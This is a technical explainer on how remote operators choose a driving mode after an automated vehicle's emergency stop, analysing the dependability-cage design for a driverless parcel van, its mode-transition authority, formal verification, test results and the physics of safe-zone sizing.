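# How remote operators choose a driving mode after an automated vehicle's emergency stop

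## What an emergency stop is and what a remote operator can do

An automated vehicle stops itself when it meets a situation it cannot handle. If nobody on board can drive, a remote operator usually takes the next step. This is a person in a control centre who watches, advises, authorises or drives the vehicle over a wireless network. Depending on the design, the operator may let the vehicle carry on as before, put it into a slower and more restricted mode, drive it remotely or leave it stopped.

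*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) describes such a case. A driverless parcel van is on its way to meet a postman when the road narrows. An on-board monitor detects an obstacle inside the area the van must keep clear and triggers an emergency stop. The van is working properly, but the gap is narrower than its normal settings allow, and waiting will not widen it. In the scenario, the remote operator studies the scene and switches the van to limited automated driving, a mode in which it drives itself more slowly and needs less free space around it. The van then gets through. The team tested parts of this scenario on a test track but did not demonstrate all of it there.

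Designs and rules differ on who may set a vehicle moving again after an emergency stop. In the van, which has a safety design from Clausthal University of Technology, only a person can release the emergency brake, by requesting another mode. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) describes a car in which a driver on board may ask to resume, but the software checks the conditions and the driver's state, chooses between manual and automated driving, and stays idle if neither is feasible. According to Kröger and Brettin's *Automated vehicles* (2026), European Union rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its stop once its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause has gone. They note that the standard ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires human interaction to resume.

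The EU wording is hard to apply to the narrow road, because the road stays the same width after the stop and only the room the van requires changes. Whether the cause has then "gone" is debatable, and Kröger and Brettin found nothing specific in the regulations about driving on with reduced performance.

### The system, its limits and its stop

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, the engineering body SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing a destination or timetable. On SAE's scale from Level 0 to Level 5, only Levels 3 and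 above have an ADS. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the ADS must be able to bring the vehicle to a stop without that help.

A Level 4 system works only inside its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it was designed for. These conditions include certain roads or a mapped area, weather, light and speeds, and may also include certain hours. A vehicle designed only for dry roads leaves its ODD when snow starts to fall, even if the vehicle has not moved.

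When the ADS cannot go on, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), which ends in a minimal risk condition (MRC). SAE International describes the MRC as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Under this definition, the vehicle may halt in its current path, pull out of the traffic lane, or drive itself back to its depot, depending on what has failed and where. A 2022 post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society criticised the term as ambiguous.

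Kröger and Brettin collected almost thirty reasons for an MRM. Some are vehicle failures, such as a loss of power or a software error. Others are external, such as flash ice, roadworks with special signals, or a dead spot in the radio network. A few are things no designer had considered. The cause matters to the operator because it determines what the vehicle can still do. A van that stopped for fog may work perfectly ten minutes later, but one with a broken sensor will not.

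If a failure is so severe that the ADS can no longer control the vehicle's motion, another vehicle function brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. SAE International treats this as a separate case and calls it a failure mitigation strategy. An operator who connects to the vehicle after such a stop may have no working ADS to re-engage.

Sources use "emergency stop" in different ways. In the Clausthal design, it is a mode in which the vehicle brakes hard and then stays stopped until the operator selects another mode. *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), a concept for remote driving, uses the term for a state in which the vehicle carries out an MRM, informs the operator and waits for new instructions. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, use it to mean an immediate halt that overrides the ADS.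 They leave it out of their scheme because they assume that an MRM always ends safely.

### When standing still is dangerous

A "minimal" risk is only the least risk the vehicle could reach at that moment, and it may not be low. Kröger and Brettin compare stopping in a live motorway lane with stopping on the hard shoulder. In a live lane, traffic approaches from behind at full speed, so the operator has a strong reason to get the vehicle moving or at least onto the hard shoulder. On the hard shoulder, the risk of staying is usually far smaller, though a change in the traffic can raise it again. On an urban or rural road, the speed difference is smaller and other drivers are more used to stationary vehicles, so even a stop in the lane is less critical. The two engineers ranked these risks by their own judgement to illustrate the dilemma and gave no measured crash rates.

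*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a last-resort mode that brakes blindly and as fast as possible, and assumes that the vehicle is then immediately in a safe state. That assumption is probably harmless on an empty side street, but a vehicle stopped on a motorway is still in danger, which is the problem the remote operator has to solve.

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a safe state from a minimal risk condition (MRC). In a safe state, the system poses no unreasonable risk. An MRC is the condition that the vehicle's safety mechanisms lead to, and its risk may be higher than people accept.

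They use the same idea to classify how systems behave when faults occur. They assign each combination of faults *f* a value *o(f)*, which is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still does its job, 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. When the value is 1, they also compare the system's remaining performance with its nominal performance, which is the performance expected without faults.

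| Behaviour | *o(f)* | Performance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | 0 | The function has ceased | A vehicle pulls over to a safe place at the roadside after a fault and stays there |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | Below nominal | An engine in limp-home mode continues the trip at reduced speed |
| Fail-operational | 1 | Nominal or better | Steering with two electric motors loses one, and the other alone supplies the full steering force |

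The steering example also shows that the label depends on what counts as the system. The broken motor goes limp, which is fail-safe for the motor, while the steering as a whole keeps working normally. If the surviving motor were too weak for the full steering range, the same fault would make the steering fail-degraded.

Vehicle designers use these words loosely. Aniculaesei and colleagues, for example, say the component that switches the parcel van's modes produces a fail-operational reaction, but in their closing discussion they call the immediate stop fail-safe. They leave for future work the reaction they would consider fail-operational, which is steering around the obstacle as a human driver would. By Stolte and colleagues' definitions, fail-safe is the better label if the van has stopped somewhere safe. A vehicle that a fault has halted in a live motorway lane may well score −1, which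 they call fail-unsafe.

Limited automated driving partly resembles the fail-degraded category, since the van keeps driving at a lower speed. But Stolte and colleagues wrote their categories for faults, and a narrow road is not a fault. Their definition also requires the system to remain in a safe state while it drives, and a van now driving with a smaller safety margin does not meet that requirement just by slowing down.

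### Assistance, driving and intervention

Everything a remote operator does starts with remote monitoring, which means looking at and judging what the vehicle sends (camera images, its position, the state of its systems). *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as part of other tasks rather than a task of its own, because monitoring alone does not move the vehicle and because people monitor well only if they know what to look for.

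Shi and colleagues quote two definitions from J3016 for the tasks that do affect the vehicle's motion. In remote assistance, a person at a distance gives a driverless vehicle information or advice so that it can continue a trip when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. In remote driving, a remote driver performs some or all of the driving task in real time, including braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear.

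In practice, remote assistance and remote driving can be hard to separate. An operator who draws a path on a screen, for example, does more than advise but doesn't steer the vehicle directly. Shi and colleagues classify the operator's role by which stage of the driving software uses the input, rather than by what the operator physically does. At the "sense" stage, the software builds a picture of the surroundings from its sensors and predicts how other road users will move. At the "plan" stage, it chooses a manoeuvre, a path and a speed. At the "act" stage, controllers turn the plan into steering, throttle and braking. If the vehicle uses the operator's input only at the sense or plan stage, the operator is assisting and the ADS is still driving. If the input goes to the act stage, the operator is driving.

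Their example is a vehicle that has stopped for a shape on the road that may be only a shadow. The operator sits at a steering wheel and pedals and "drives" straight over the shape. If the software uses this input only to classify the shape as harmless, and then does its own planning and steering, the operator has given remote assistance, even though they used a steering wheel.

The test is clearer than a list of input devices, but applying it requires knowing the vehicle's software. In *Trajectory Guidance*, the operator sends the vehicle a trajectory to follow, must watch the vehicle throughout and bears full responsibility for its behaviour. The concept's designers class it as remote driving. The test gives the same result if the trajectory passes straight to the controller. If the vehicle first reworks the path and speed, the input arguably enters at the plan stage, which would make the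 operator an assistant even though the work is the same.

Choosing a driving mode is even harder to classify. An operator who switches the parcel van to limited automated driving changes how fast the ADS may drive and how much free space it must keep. The operator does not give the van new information about the obstacle, propose a path, or steer.

Wolf and colleagues' category of remote intervention comes closer. The operator overrides the ADS to directly influence the vehicle's movement or status, but neither cooperates with the ADS nor drives the vehicle. Examples include releasing a vehicle to start or continue its journey, ordering it to a safe halt, deactivating the ADS, and sounding the horn to make the vehicle more noticeable. Wolf and colleagues note that other publications often omit this category or include it in assistance or driving.

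Their diagram of vehicle states shows where it applies after an MRM. The vehicle waits in its MRC with the ADS still running. If the reason for the stop has gone and the route is passable, the operator gives the go-ahead and the ADS drives off on a path it has calculated itself. If the ADS has no valid path, for instance because something blocks the road, the operator can enter an alternative manoeuvre through remote assistance or remote driving. If neither the go-ahead nor an alternative manoeuvre will work, the operator deactivates the ADS and someone has to go to the vehicle. The go-ahead and the deactivation are both interventions.

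Most options in a mode menu fit these categories fairly directly. Resuming normal automated driving is a release, and ordering a stop is an intervention. Selecting remote driving is a momentary intervention, and the steering that follows is remote driving in the ordinary sense. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a later description of the Clausthal approach, the operator changes driving modes and triggers remote emergency stops through the same interface, which suggests that the engineers also see these as the same kind of command. Limited automated driving fits less neatly because it is a release with altered limits, and Wolf and colleagues' diagram has no separate state for it.

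Shi and colleagues would probably classify the mode command as assistance, since speed limits and clearances feed into planning. They also count an operator's decision to deactivate a defective vehicle as assistance, which fits poorly with their own definition of assistance as help in continuing a trip. Maria-Magdalena Wolf is an author of both papers, so the difference is hardly a dispute between research groups. The frameworks differ because they have different purposes. Shi and colleagues want to determine who is driving, and an ADS that receives a mode command still drives itself, so the command does look like assistance.

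However, "intervention" is the more useful label for someone deciding whether a stopped van should move, because it shows which safeguard is missing. With remote assistance, the ADS can still check the operator's suggestion and replan or refuse. With remote driving, the operator controls the vehicle from moment to moment and can correct a mistake as it develops. A switch to limited automated driving provides neither protection in full, because the ADS does the driving and checks the road against a margin that the operator has just reduced.

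Delay, attention and authority limit how good that decision can be. Pictures and commands take time to cross the network, and the connection may fail once the vehicle is moving. The operator may have been occupied with other vehicles until the alarm, and must work out what has happened from a few screens. The operator can also give only the orders that the vehicle's software and the law allow.

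## How authority to change modes is divided between vehicle and operator

In the Clausthal design, the vehicle can stop itself, but only a person can set it moving again. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how the software enforces this. The article came out of VanAssist, a German research project that developed a prototype driverless parcel van between October 2018 and June 2021. TU Braunschweig, one of the partners, describes a "rendezvous mode" in which the van and the deliverer meet at agreed stopping points. Between those points, the van drives alone while a control centre watches it. Clausthal contributed the safety concept, which pairs an on-board monitor with a person in the control centre and sets rules for passing control between them.

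### From the sensors to the driving mode

The onboard monitor, called the dependability cage, receives the vehicle's speed, steering angle, camera images and lidar point cloud. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor uses these data to check that the ADS does not drive the vehicle into a static obstacle and that it drives only while the camera delivers usable images.

For the first condition, the cage computes the safe zone from the current speed and steering angle. The inner part, the clear zone, is based on the braking path. The outer part, the focus zone, adds a constant margin to it. *Connected Dependability Cage* explains that the whole focus zone must be free for full automated driving, while the degraded modes need only the clear zone to be free. A lidar detector counts the points inside the zone and reports an obstacle when the count passes a threshold, without identifying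 what the obstacle is.

An equally simple detector checks the camera by measuring how sharp the image is, and reports the image as invalid if the sharpness falls below a set value. Leaves on the lens and darkness can both cause this, and the detector reports them in the same way, although a passer-by can only do something about the leaves.

Both results go to a component called mode control, which also receives the operator's requests from the control centre. Mode control computes the driving mode and sends it to the ADS, whose modules the system can switch on, switch off or replace with a backup. An operator who selects a mode on the screen is therefore making a request, and the ADS changes only when mode control sends it the new mode.

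*Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (Aslam, Aniculaesei and colleagues, 2023) describes how that request is handled in LogiSmile, a follow-up project in which the van works with a small delivery robot. After a fail-safe stop, only the remote operator may select the next mode, and mode control then triggers it based on the monitor's current output. Leaving the stop therefore seems to require both the operator's request and acceptable sensor readings. This is consistent with the laboratory test in the 2025 article, where the operator returned the vehicle to full automated driving on the condition that the safe zone was clear.

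Neither paper specifies what mode control does if the operator requests full automated driving while the bin is still in the zone. It might refuse the request, or accept it and immediately stop the van again, so the van cannot proceed in either case. If the operator requests limited automated driving instead, the cage applies the smaller zone, and the bin may now lie outside it. The operator therefore cannot override the alarm, but may be able to choose a mode in which it no longer applies.

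The operator can also switch the cage off. In their 2023 paper, Aniculaesei and colleagues list two settings for the cage, on and off, and the control centre can request either. In the laboratory procedure, the operator switches it on before the vehicle's first trip. With the cage off, the monitor no longer triggers an emergency stop, so the ADS and the person watching have to decide whether to make one. Neither the 2023 paper nor the 2025 article gives conditions for switching the cage off. This is a serious omission because the argument that the vehicle will stop itself depends on the cage being on.

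### What the operator sees

The control centre receives the lidar and camera data and the results from the cage. A status panel shows whether the camera data is valid, the state of the current mission (inactive, active, blocked or completed), the driving mode, and whether anything is in the safe zone. Next to it, a drawing shows the vehicle as a blue rectangle, the clear zone in green, the focus zone in orange and the lidar points as black dots. The operator also has the front and rear camera pictures, a small map and a list of destinations.

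In the VanAssist version, the status panel distinguishes three cases: the safe zone is free, something is in the focus zone, or something is in the clear zone. This helps the operator choose a mode, because an obstacle in the focus zone alone suggests that limited automated driving might get the van past it. The LogiSmile panel that Aslam and colleagues describe shows only free or occupied, so the operator has to look at the drawing to see how deep the obstacle sits.

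This display can mislead an operator, though none of the papers discusses the problem. The cage computes the zone from the current speed, so the zone shrinks as the vehicle brakes. After the stop, the display may show it as "free" even though the bin is still a metre or two ahead. If the operator takes this as permission to resume full automated driving, the van may set off, gain speed and stop again as the zone grows back over the bin. The camera picture and the drawing together should prevent this mistake, but the status line alone won't.

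The operator must transfer the control rights for a vehicle to their own centre before any of the mode buttons work. The engineers included this step so that several centres could share a large fleet. A vehicle crossing from one centre's area into another's would disconnect from the first centre and connect to the second. Aniculaesei and colleagues compare this to air traffic control, where each tower handles only the aircraft in its area, and describe a network of control centres as a future challenge.

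### The modes and who may change them

The design has four main modes. In full automated driving, the ADS alone is responsible for the driving task. In limited automated driving, it shares responsibility with the operator. In remote manual driving, the operator drives. In an emergency stop, the operator is responsible, even if the cage triggered the stop.

The interface offers a fifth mode, in-place manual driving, for a person in the vehicle. The diagram in the 2025 article does not show this mode separately, but has a state labelled "(Remote) Manual Driving", which probably covers both in-place and remote driving. The 2023 paper uses "safety driver" for both a person in the vehicle and one in the control centre. It is therefore hard to tell whether a person in the vehicle may take the wheel directly or must first ask the control centre to select the mode.

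Aniculaesei and colleagues rank these modes by how much a human intervenes. Full automated driving is level zero, limited automated driving is intermediate, and both remote driving and the emergency stop are at the maximum. They call a move up this scale a degradation and a move down an upgrade. The ranking follows responsibility rather than effort, so driving a van through a video link and looking at a parked van share the top level despite very different working conditions.

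Four modes allow twelve transitions. The article's diagram also has twelve labels, nine for the operator alone and three for either the ADS or the operator. The table below is based on the interpretation that the three shared labels mark the three transitions into an emergency stop.

| From | To full automated | To limited automated | To remote manual | To emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automated | – | Operator | Operator | Vehicle or operator |
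| Limited automated | Operator | – | Operator | Vehicle or operator |
| Remote manual | Operator | Operator | – | Vehicle or operator |
| Emergency stop | Operator | Operator | Operator | – |

This placement is an inference, but the group's 2023 paper supports it. In that paper, the operator can request an emergency stop from the control panel, and the cage can trigger one whenever it is on and detects a violation. The paper does not restrict this to particular driving modes. A person initiates every other change in the table.

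The vehicle can brake even while a remote driver is steering, if the cage is on and an obstacle enters the zone. This protects against a driver who has misjudged a distance on a screen. It could also stop a competent driver partway through a tight gap, which may be one reason for letting the operator switch the cage off.

The LogiSmile paper contradicts the table on one point. According to its summary and introduction, the cage responds to a safety violation by switching the vehicle either to an emergency stop or to limited automated driving. That would give the vehicle authority over the step from full to limited automated driving. The 2025 article reserves this step for the operator and mentions giving it to the vehicle only as a possible future extension. The more detailed description of mode control in Aslam and colleagues does not resolve the contradiction, because it says only that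 the computed mode may be normal, degraded or fail-safe depending on inputs that include the operator's requests. The group has published both accounts, but the later and more specific one is probably the better guide to what the prototype did.

### A bin, a ball and leaves on the lens

The VanAssist team illustrated the rules with three situations. In the first, an object such as a rubbish bin stands at the side of the narrow road. After the emergency stop, the cage sends the control centre a message requesting more human intervention. The operator sees on the live pictures that the bin blocks only part of the lane, selects limited automated driving, and keeps watching as the van tries again, ready to stop it.

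Once past the bin, the van sends a request to return to full automated driving, and the operator has to confirm that the problem is over and restore the original safety distance. If the distance were not restored, the van could keep driving with the smaller margin long after the narrow stretch had ended. This design prevents an unauthorised return to full automated driving, but it relies on the operator to respond promptly, since the van stays in the weaker mode until then.

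The second case starts with the same alarm. A person is playing with a ball in the road (children, in the 2023 version), points appear in the safe zone, and the van stops. This time the operator waits until the road is empty, then selects full automated driving directly.

In this design, the cage stops the van and the operator must work out why it stopped, because the right mode depends entirely on the reason. The lidar detector registers both the bin and the person only as points in a zone. The operator must recognise that the bin will stay put and the person will probably leave, and that reducing the safety distance is tolerable beside a bin but a bad idea beside a child chasing a ball.

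In the third case, leaves cover the front camera while the van is waiting at a meeting point. The van is already stationary, so the emergency stop mainly keeps it from driving off. The operator sees the blockage on the camera picture, cannot clear it remotely, and asks the postman to clean the lens. Once the postman has done so and reported back, the operator checks the live picture and only then selects full automated driving.

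Here the control centre keeps the authority to release the van, even though the postman, who solved the problem, is standing next to it. That makes some sense, because the operator, unlike the postman, can see whether the vehicle's camera now gives a usable image. But the postman can see whether a dog has crawled under the van. Although the procedure uses both the postman's report and the camera picture, it doesn't require the operator to ask about anything other than the lens.

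None of the three cases involves remote driving. A skip that blocked the whole lane would probably require remote driving or somebody on site, since a smaller safety distance does not help when there is no gap. Aniculaesei and colleagues mention obstacles that block the path completely, but the only one they work through is the person with the ball, who walks away.

### What the formal verification covers

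The engineers built mode control as a state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states and moves between them according to fixed rules. They modelled it in SCADE, a commercial tool for safety-critical software, which generated the code from the model. The tool's makers have had the code generator qualified for this purpose, and the generated code matches the model's behaviour one to one. Anything proved about the model should therefore also hold for the code in the vehicle.

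SCADE includes a model checker, a program that searches every state the state machine can reach for one that breaks a precisely stated property. If it finds none, the property holds in every case, including combinations of inputs that no tester would have thought of. Otherwise, it returns the steps that led to the failure, so the engineers can see what went wrong.

Properties of this kind often use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The article does not print the ones the team checked, but the rule that only an operator can end an emergency stop could look like this:

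G ((*m* = stop and not *r*) → X (*m* = stop))

Here *m* is the current mode, and *r* is true when the operator has requested another one. G means "always" and X means "in the next step". The formula means that if the vehicle is in an emergency stop and nobody has requested another mode, it will still be in an emergency stop at the next step. A model checker can prove or disprove this for a machine with four states and a handful of inputs. Road tests can't prove it, because even after a thousand runs without an unwanted restart, one could still happen on the next run.

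Aniculaesei and colleagues say the verification shows that the ADS always operates in one of the four defined modes. This is useful because it rules out a state in which the ADS and the operator each leave the driving to the other. The result is modest, though, because a van heading for a bin its lidar has missed can still be in a defined mode, full automated driving.

The model checker assumes that its inputs are correct. If the lidar detector reports a free zone, the model treats the zone as free. The proof does not show whether the threshold for lidar points is right, whether the brakes can stop the van within the zone, or whether limited automated driving leaves enough room beside a cyclist. It also does not cover the operator's judgement, since the state machine's rules allow an operator to select full automated driving while a child is still behind a parked car.

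In one passage, the article makes a stronger claim, that verification ensures the vehicle stays in a safe state throughout the transfer of responsibility, provided that delays between the vehicle and the control centre and between the sensors and the rest of the ADS are negligible. Both delays matter because mode control acts on the latest inputs it has, and the road may have changed since then. Real networks always have some delay, and the article does not report the measurements needed to tell whether the claim holds in practice. It assumes a fast, low-delay network, such as the one at a test field in Lower Saxony with 280 km of equipped roads, but leaves connecting the control centre to it for later.

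Even with no delay, the state machine alone could not support the claim. Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one without unreasonable risk, which depends on where the van has stopped and what is approaching from behind. Mode control has no input for either. The verification is best read as a strong guarantee about who can change the mode and a much weaker argument that the resulting situation is safe.

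### The tests on a model car and a full-size van

The team first tried the system indoors on a 1:8 model car with a flat-scanning lidar, a camera, motion sensors and indoor positioning. The track was made of black mats, one metre square, with road markings. The team tested the control-centre screens and two emergency stops, one for an obstacle in the safe zone and one for a covered camera. After each stop, the operator could see the reason on the screen and release the vehicle once somebody had dealt with the problem.

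Moving to a real vehicle was harder. PLUTO, a full-size electric vehicle custom-built for the project, ran on a test track in Braunschweig. Its eight lidar sensors covered every direction and produced far more data than the model car's single sensor, but also more noise, some of it from sunlight. The noise included points where there was nothing, and because the safety system counts points, it would stop the vehicle for those too. The team ignored points below a certain height, grouped the rest into objects, and adjusted the safe zone to match how PLUTO braked and steered. PLUTO then drove several laps without stopping unnecessarily.

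For the camera check, the 2023 paper describes a piece of cloth in front of the lens, and the 2025 article describes a translucent bag over it. The detector detected the bag as an obstruction, and the vehicle went into an emergency stop. Aniculaesei and colleagues noted in 2023 that the ground filter did not always reliably separate the road surface from relevant objects.

The report of the obstacle test in the 2025 article contains a figure that cannot be right as it stands. The team drove PLUTO towards a static object at 5 to 20 m/s, it says, and the system requested the emergency stop 1 m before impact. The constant deceleration *a* needed to stop from a speed *v* within a distance *d* is

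*a* = *v*² / (2*d*)

Stopping within 1 m requires a deceleration of 12.5 m/s² from 5 m/s and 200 m/s² from 20 m/s. A car braking hard on dry asphalt manages roughly 8 to 10 m/s². The article calls the test a success, but on these numbers PLUTO would have hit the object in every run.

The 2023 paper describes what looks like the same test on the same vehicle, but it gives the speeds as about 5 to 20 km/h and says the emergency stop brought PLUTO to a full stop at least 1 m before the obstacle. The 2025 wording is most likely a mistake that changed kilometres per hour to metres per second and the final gap to the trigger distance. Correcting the unit alone would not be enough, since stopping from 20 km/h within 1 m still takes a deceleration of about 15 m/s². With both corrections, the test is plausible. A van braking at a moderate 5 m/s² from 20 km/h needs about 3 m, so to stop 1 m short of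 the obstacle, the cage would have to trigger the stop at least 4 m before it, plus whatever distance the van covers before the brakes take effect.

Twenty metres per second is 72 km/h, a typical speed on a rural road, while 20 km/h is about the speed of a cyclist. If the figure is 20 km/h, which is the more credible reading, the team has shown that PLUTO can stop itself for a static obstacle at low speed on a closed track. A parcel van in ordinary city traffic drives more than twice as fast, and braking distance grows with the square of speed.

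Neither paper reports the number of runs, how often the cage missed an obstacle, or how often it stopped unnecessarily before the adjustments. Both describe the evaluation as qualitative. The tests used static obstacles, which matches the first safety condition but provides little support for the ball case, where the difficulty is a moving person.

There is even less evidence for limited automated driving itself. The 2025 article's test-track section describes the operator switching to the limited mode and the van attempting the narrow road again, but it largely repeats the wording of the scenario. It does not give the width of the gap, the van's speed or its distance from the obstacle, so it is difficult to tell how narrow a road PLUTO managed or how much the mode reduced the safety distance.

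The team checked that the buttons and displays worked but did not study how operators use them: how long people take to understand a stop, how often they pick the wrong mode, or whether they can manage when several vans need help at once. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because the design leaves nine of the twelve mode changes to the operator alone. Aslam and colleagues do report a further demonstration outside the Braunschweig track, in an urban-like test environment in Hamburg in 2022.

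### Changing modes without stopping first

In their outlook, Aniculaesei and colleagues suggest that the ADS might request a direct change from full to limited automated driving, without the emergency stop. The van would steer gently around the obstacle while the operator watched and kept a hand near the stop button. After passing the obstacle, the van would request a return to full automated driving.

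The attraction is obvious for the bin, since any driver would slow down and go round it. A van that brakes hard, waits for a remote operator to look at a screen and then creeps past will at least annoy the drivers behind it. The article opens with a similar example, in which a broken-down car juts into a motorway lane and the operator temporarily lowers the automated vehicle's speed so that it can pass without stopping. Stopping in the lane would be the most dangerous option.

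If "ask" means that the operator must approve the change before it happens, the van needs the answer while it is still moving. At 20 km/h it covers 5.6 m every second, so an operator who needs five seconds to look and decide must get the request at least 28 m before the van would have to begin braking. The van could slow down early to give the operator more time, and the emergency stop would have to remain the default if no answer came. With these two additions, the proposal keeps the present division of authority and only makes the decision happen earlier.

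Letting the van change the mode first and the operator object afterwards would divide authority differently. The existing rule resembles the safety principle that a machine may always make itself more cautious but needs permission to become less so. That principle works for an emergency stop, at least where stopping is harmless, but not for limited automated driving, which is more cautious in lowering the speed and less cautious in shrinking the safe zone. Aniculaesei and colleagues wrote that responsibility is shared in that mode because weakening the safety criteria requires careful oversight by the remote operator. A van that entered the mode by itself would be relaxing its own safety check just after that check had failed.

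The vehicle would also have to tell the bin from the child, which the lidar detector cannot do. At present, the stop gives the operator time to make that distinction while the vehicle is stationary. Skipping the stop safely would require the vehicle to recognise what is in the way and predict whether it will stay there. A planned addition would have the vehicle assess how unfamiliar a situation is before degrading. Until that works, the case for going straight to the limited mode is strongest where the operator has already seen the obstacle, as in the motorway example, and weakest where the cage has found only an unexplained cluster of points.

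The group's latest paper, *Connected Dependability Cage*, also moves authority towards the vehicle, this time over how it perceives the road. Several AI models identify objects in parallel, and the cage compares their results inside the safe zone. A voting component drops a model that disagrees with the majority. If a scene looks unlike anything in the training data, the cage switches to a simpler program that measures the shapes of lidar clusters without a learned model. The vehicle would make both changes without human approval, and could then continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop.

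In the tests so far, the cage has only triggered emergency stops. The team fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with sensors and drove it around a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld. In one test, the camera model took a poster of a car on a box for a truck, while the lidar model did not recognise it as a vehicle, and the disagreement triggered a stop. With only two models there is no majority, so the cage could not determine which one to drop. In a second test, a person lying on the road triggered a stop because the training data contained nobody in that posture. After the team retrained the model on the recorded scene, it recognised the person and the alarm no longer went off, so the rest of the driving software has to brake for the person.

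The team tested each monitor separately and did not test the automatic switch to the simpler program. In future work, they plan to return to mode control and how the vehicle should degrade.

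## What limited automated driving gives up and what must replace it

When the operator selects limited automated driving, the van's top speed falls, the cage keeps a smaller zone free of obstacles, and the operator shares responsibility for safety with the ADS. The mode's safety depends on how well the lower speed matches the smaller zone. Aniculaesei and colleagues give neither the speed limit nor the size of the zone in metres, but the safe speed for a given zone follows from basic physics.

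### How the vehicle computes the safe zone

An early version of the computation appeared in *Assuring the Safety of End-to-End Learning-Based Autonomous Driving through Runtime Monitoring* (Zhang, Grieser and colleagues, 2020). According to Aslam and colleagues, Helsch and colleagues (2022) then adapted it to the parcel van and its noisy lidar data.

Besides speed and steering angle, the computation takes account of the van's physical dimensions. If the van is driving straight, the zone is a rectangle. If it is turning, the zone is a segment of a circle that follows the curve. In simplified form, the lengths ahead of the van are

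full automated driving: *L* = *d*(*v*) + *c*

limited automated driving: *L* = *d*(*v*)

where *d*(*v*), the length of the clear zone, is the distance needed to stop from speed *v*, and *c* is the constant margin that the focus zone adds. This is a reconstruction from the group's verbal descriptions, not their published formula.

In the reconstruction, the zone shrinks partly because the van drives more slowly and needs less road to stop. This part of the reduction does not reduce safety. The rest comes from dropping the margin *c*, which removes the van's reserve for things the braking calculation may get wrong, such as a slippery road, worn brakes, a late detection or an obstacle that moves.

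Slowing down in full automated driving would not be enough, because the margin *c* stays the same at any speed. An obstacle closer than *c* blocks the van even when it is moving very slowly.

### Stopping distance and the speed limit

Suppose an obstacle enters the zone while the van is travelling at speed *v*. For a short time *t*, the software reacts and the brakes build up pressure, and the van covers a distance *vt* at its original speed. It then slows at a constant deceleration *a* and stops after *v*/*a* seconds. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so the braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*). The total is

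*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Solving for *v* gives the highest speed from which the van can stop within a given distance:

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

With *t* = 0.3 s and *a* = 4 m/s² (moderate braking), a 10 m zone covers a stop from about 28 km/h, and a 2 m zone covers a stop from about 11 km/h. These values of *t* and *a* are illustrative, not measurements from PLUTO. If the margin *c* were 1 m, changing from full automated driving at 28 km/h to limited automated driving at 11 km/h would shorten the zone from 11 m to 2 m. Of that 9 m reduction, 8 m would come from the lower speed and 1 m from losing the margin.

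If the zone shrank to 2 m while the van kept driving at 28 km/h, the van would cover 2.3 m before the brakes took hold, so it would hit the obstacle at full speed. At 20 km/h, it would have about 30 cm left for braking and would still hit the obstacle at about 19 km/h. A smaller zone therefore protects against a frontal collision only if the software enforces a matching speed limit, and the operator should not be able to change one without the other.

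Even a matching speed limit leaves no safety margin. On snow, the tyres might brake at only 2 m/s², and the van would need 3.1 m to stop from 11 km/h. A 1 m margin would have covered nearly all of the extra distance in full automated driving, but in limited automated driving the van hits the obstacle unless the speed limit already allows for snow.

The formula also assumes that the obstacle stands still. The van takes about one second to stop from 11 km/h, and a person walking towards it covers almost 1.5 m in that time. A 2 m zone that is long enough for the bin is therefore too short for a person walking towards the van.

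*Detecting What Matters* (2025) describes a method for finding unfamiliar objects near a vehicle, and it uses a simpler rule. Its "danger zone" turns with the steering angle and has a depth of twice the speed in metres per second plus a fixed minimum distance. At 11 km/h, the depth is about 6 m plus the minimum, far more than the van needs to stop. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the zone's depth grows only in proportion to speed. With the values of *t* and *a* above, the speed-dependent part becomes too short to stop within at about 49 km/h. This matters less than it would if the zone triggered the brakes, because the zone only selects which objects to examine.

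### Clearance at the sides

Stopping distance is only part of the problem on the narrow road, because the van also has to pass the bin. If the zone became shorter but no narrower, a van driving straight on would get closer to the bin and then stop again. To get past, the van has to steer further away from it or accept less room at its sides. Aniculaesei and colleagues do not say how much of the constant margin lies at the sides.

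In an invented example, a van 2.0 m wide approaches a 2.7 m gap between a bin and a wall. In full automated driving, it must keep 0.5 m free on each side, so it needs 3.0 m and stops. In limited automated driving, it must keep only 0.25 m, so it needs 2.5 m and may proceed. If it drives exactly through the middle, it has 0.35 m on each side.

Driving more slowly does not widen the gap, although it may help the van steer more accurately. Small steering errors matter because the van is long. At an angle *θ* to the road, a van of width *W* and length *L* takes up a width of

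*W* cos *θ* + *L* sin *θ*

At 2°, the van takes up 2.19 m and still just meets the 0.25 m requirement. At 3°, it takes up 2.29 m, which leaves only about 0.21 m on each side. The cage would stop it halfway through the gap, where it would be harder to help than in front of the bin.

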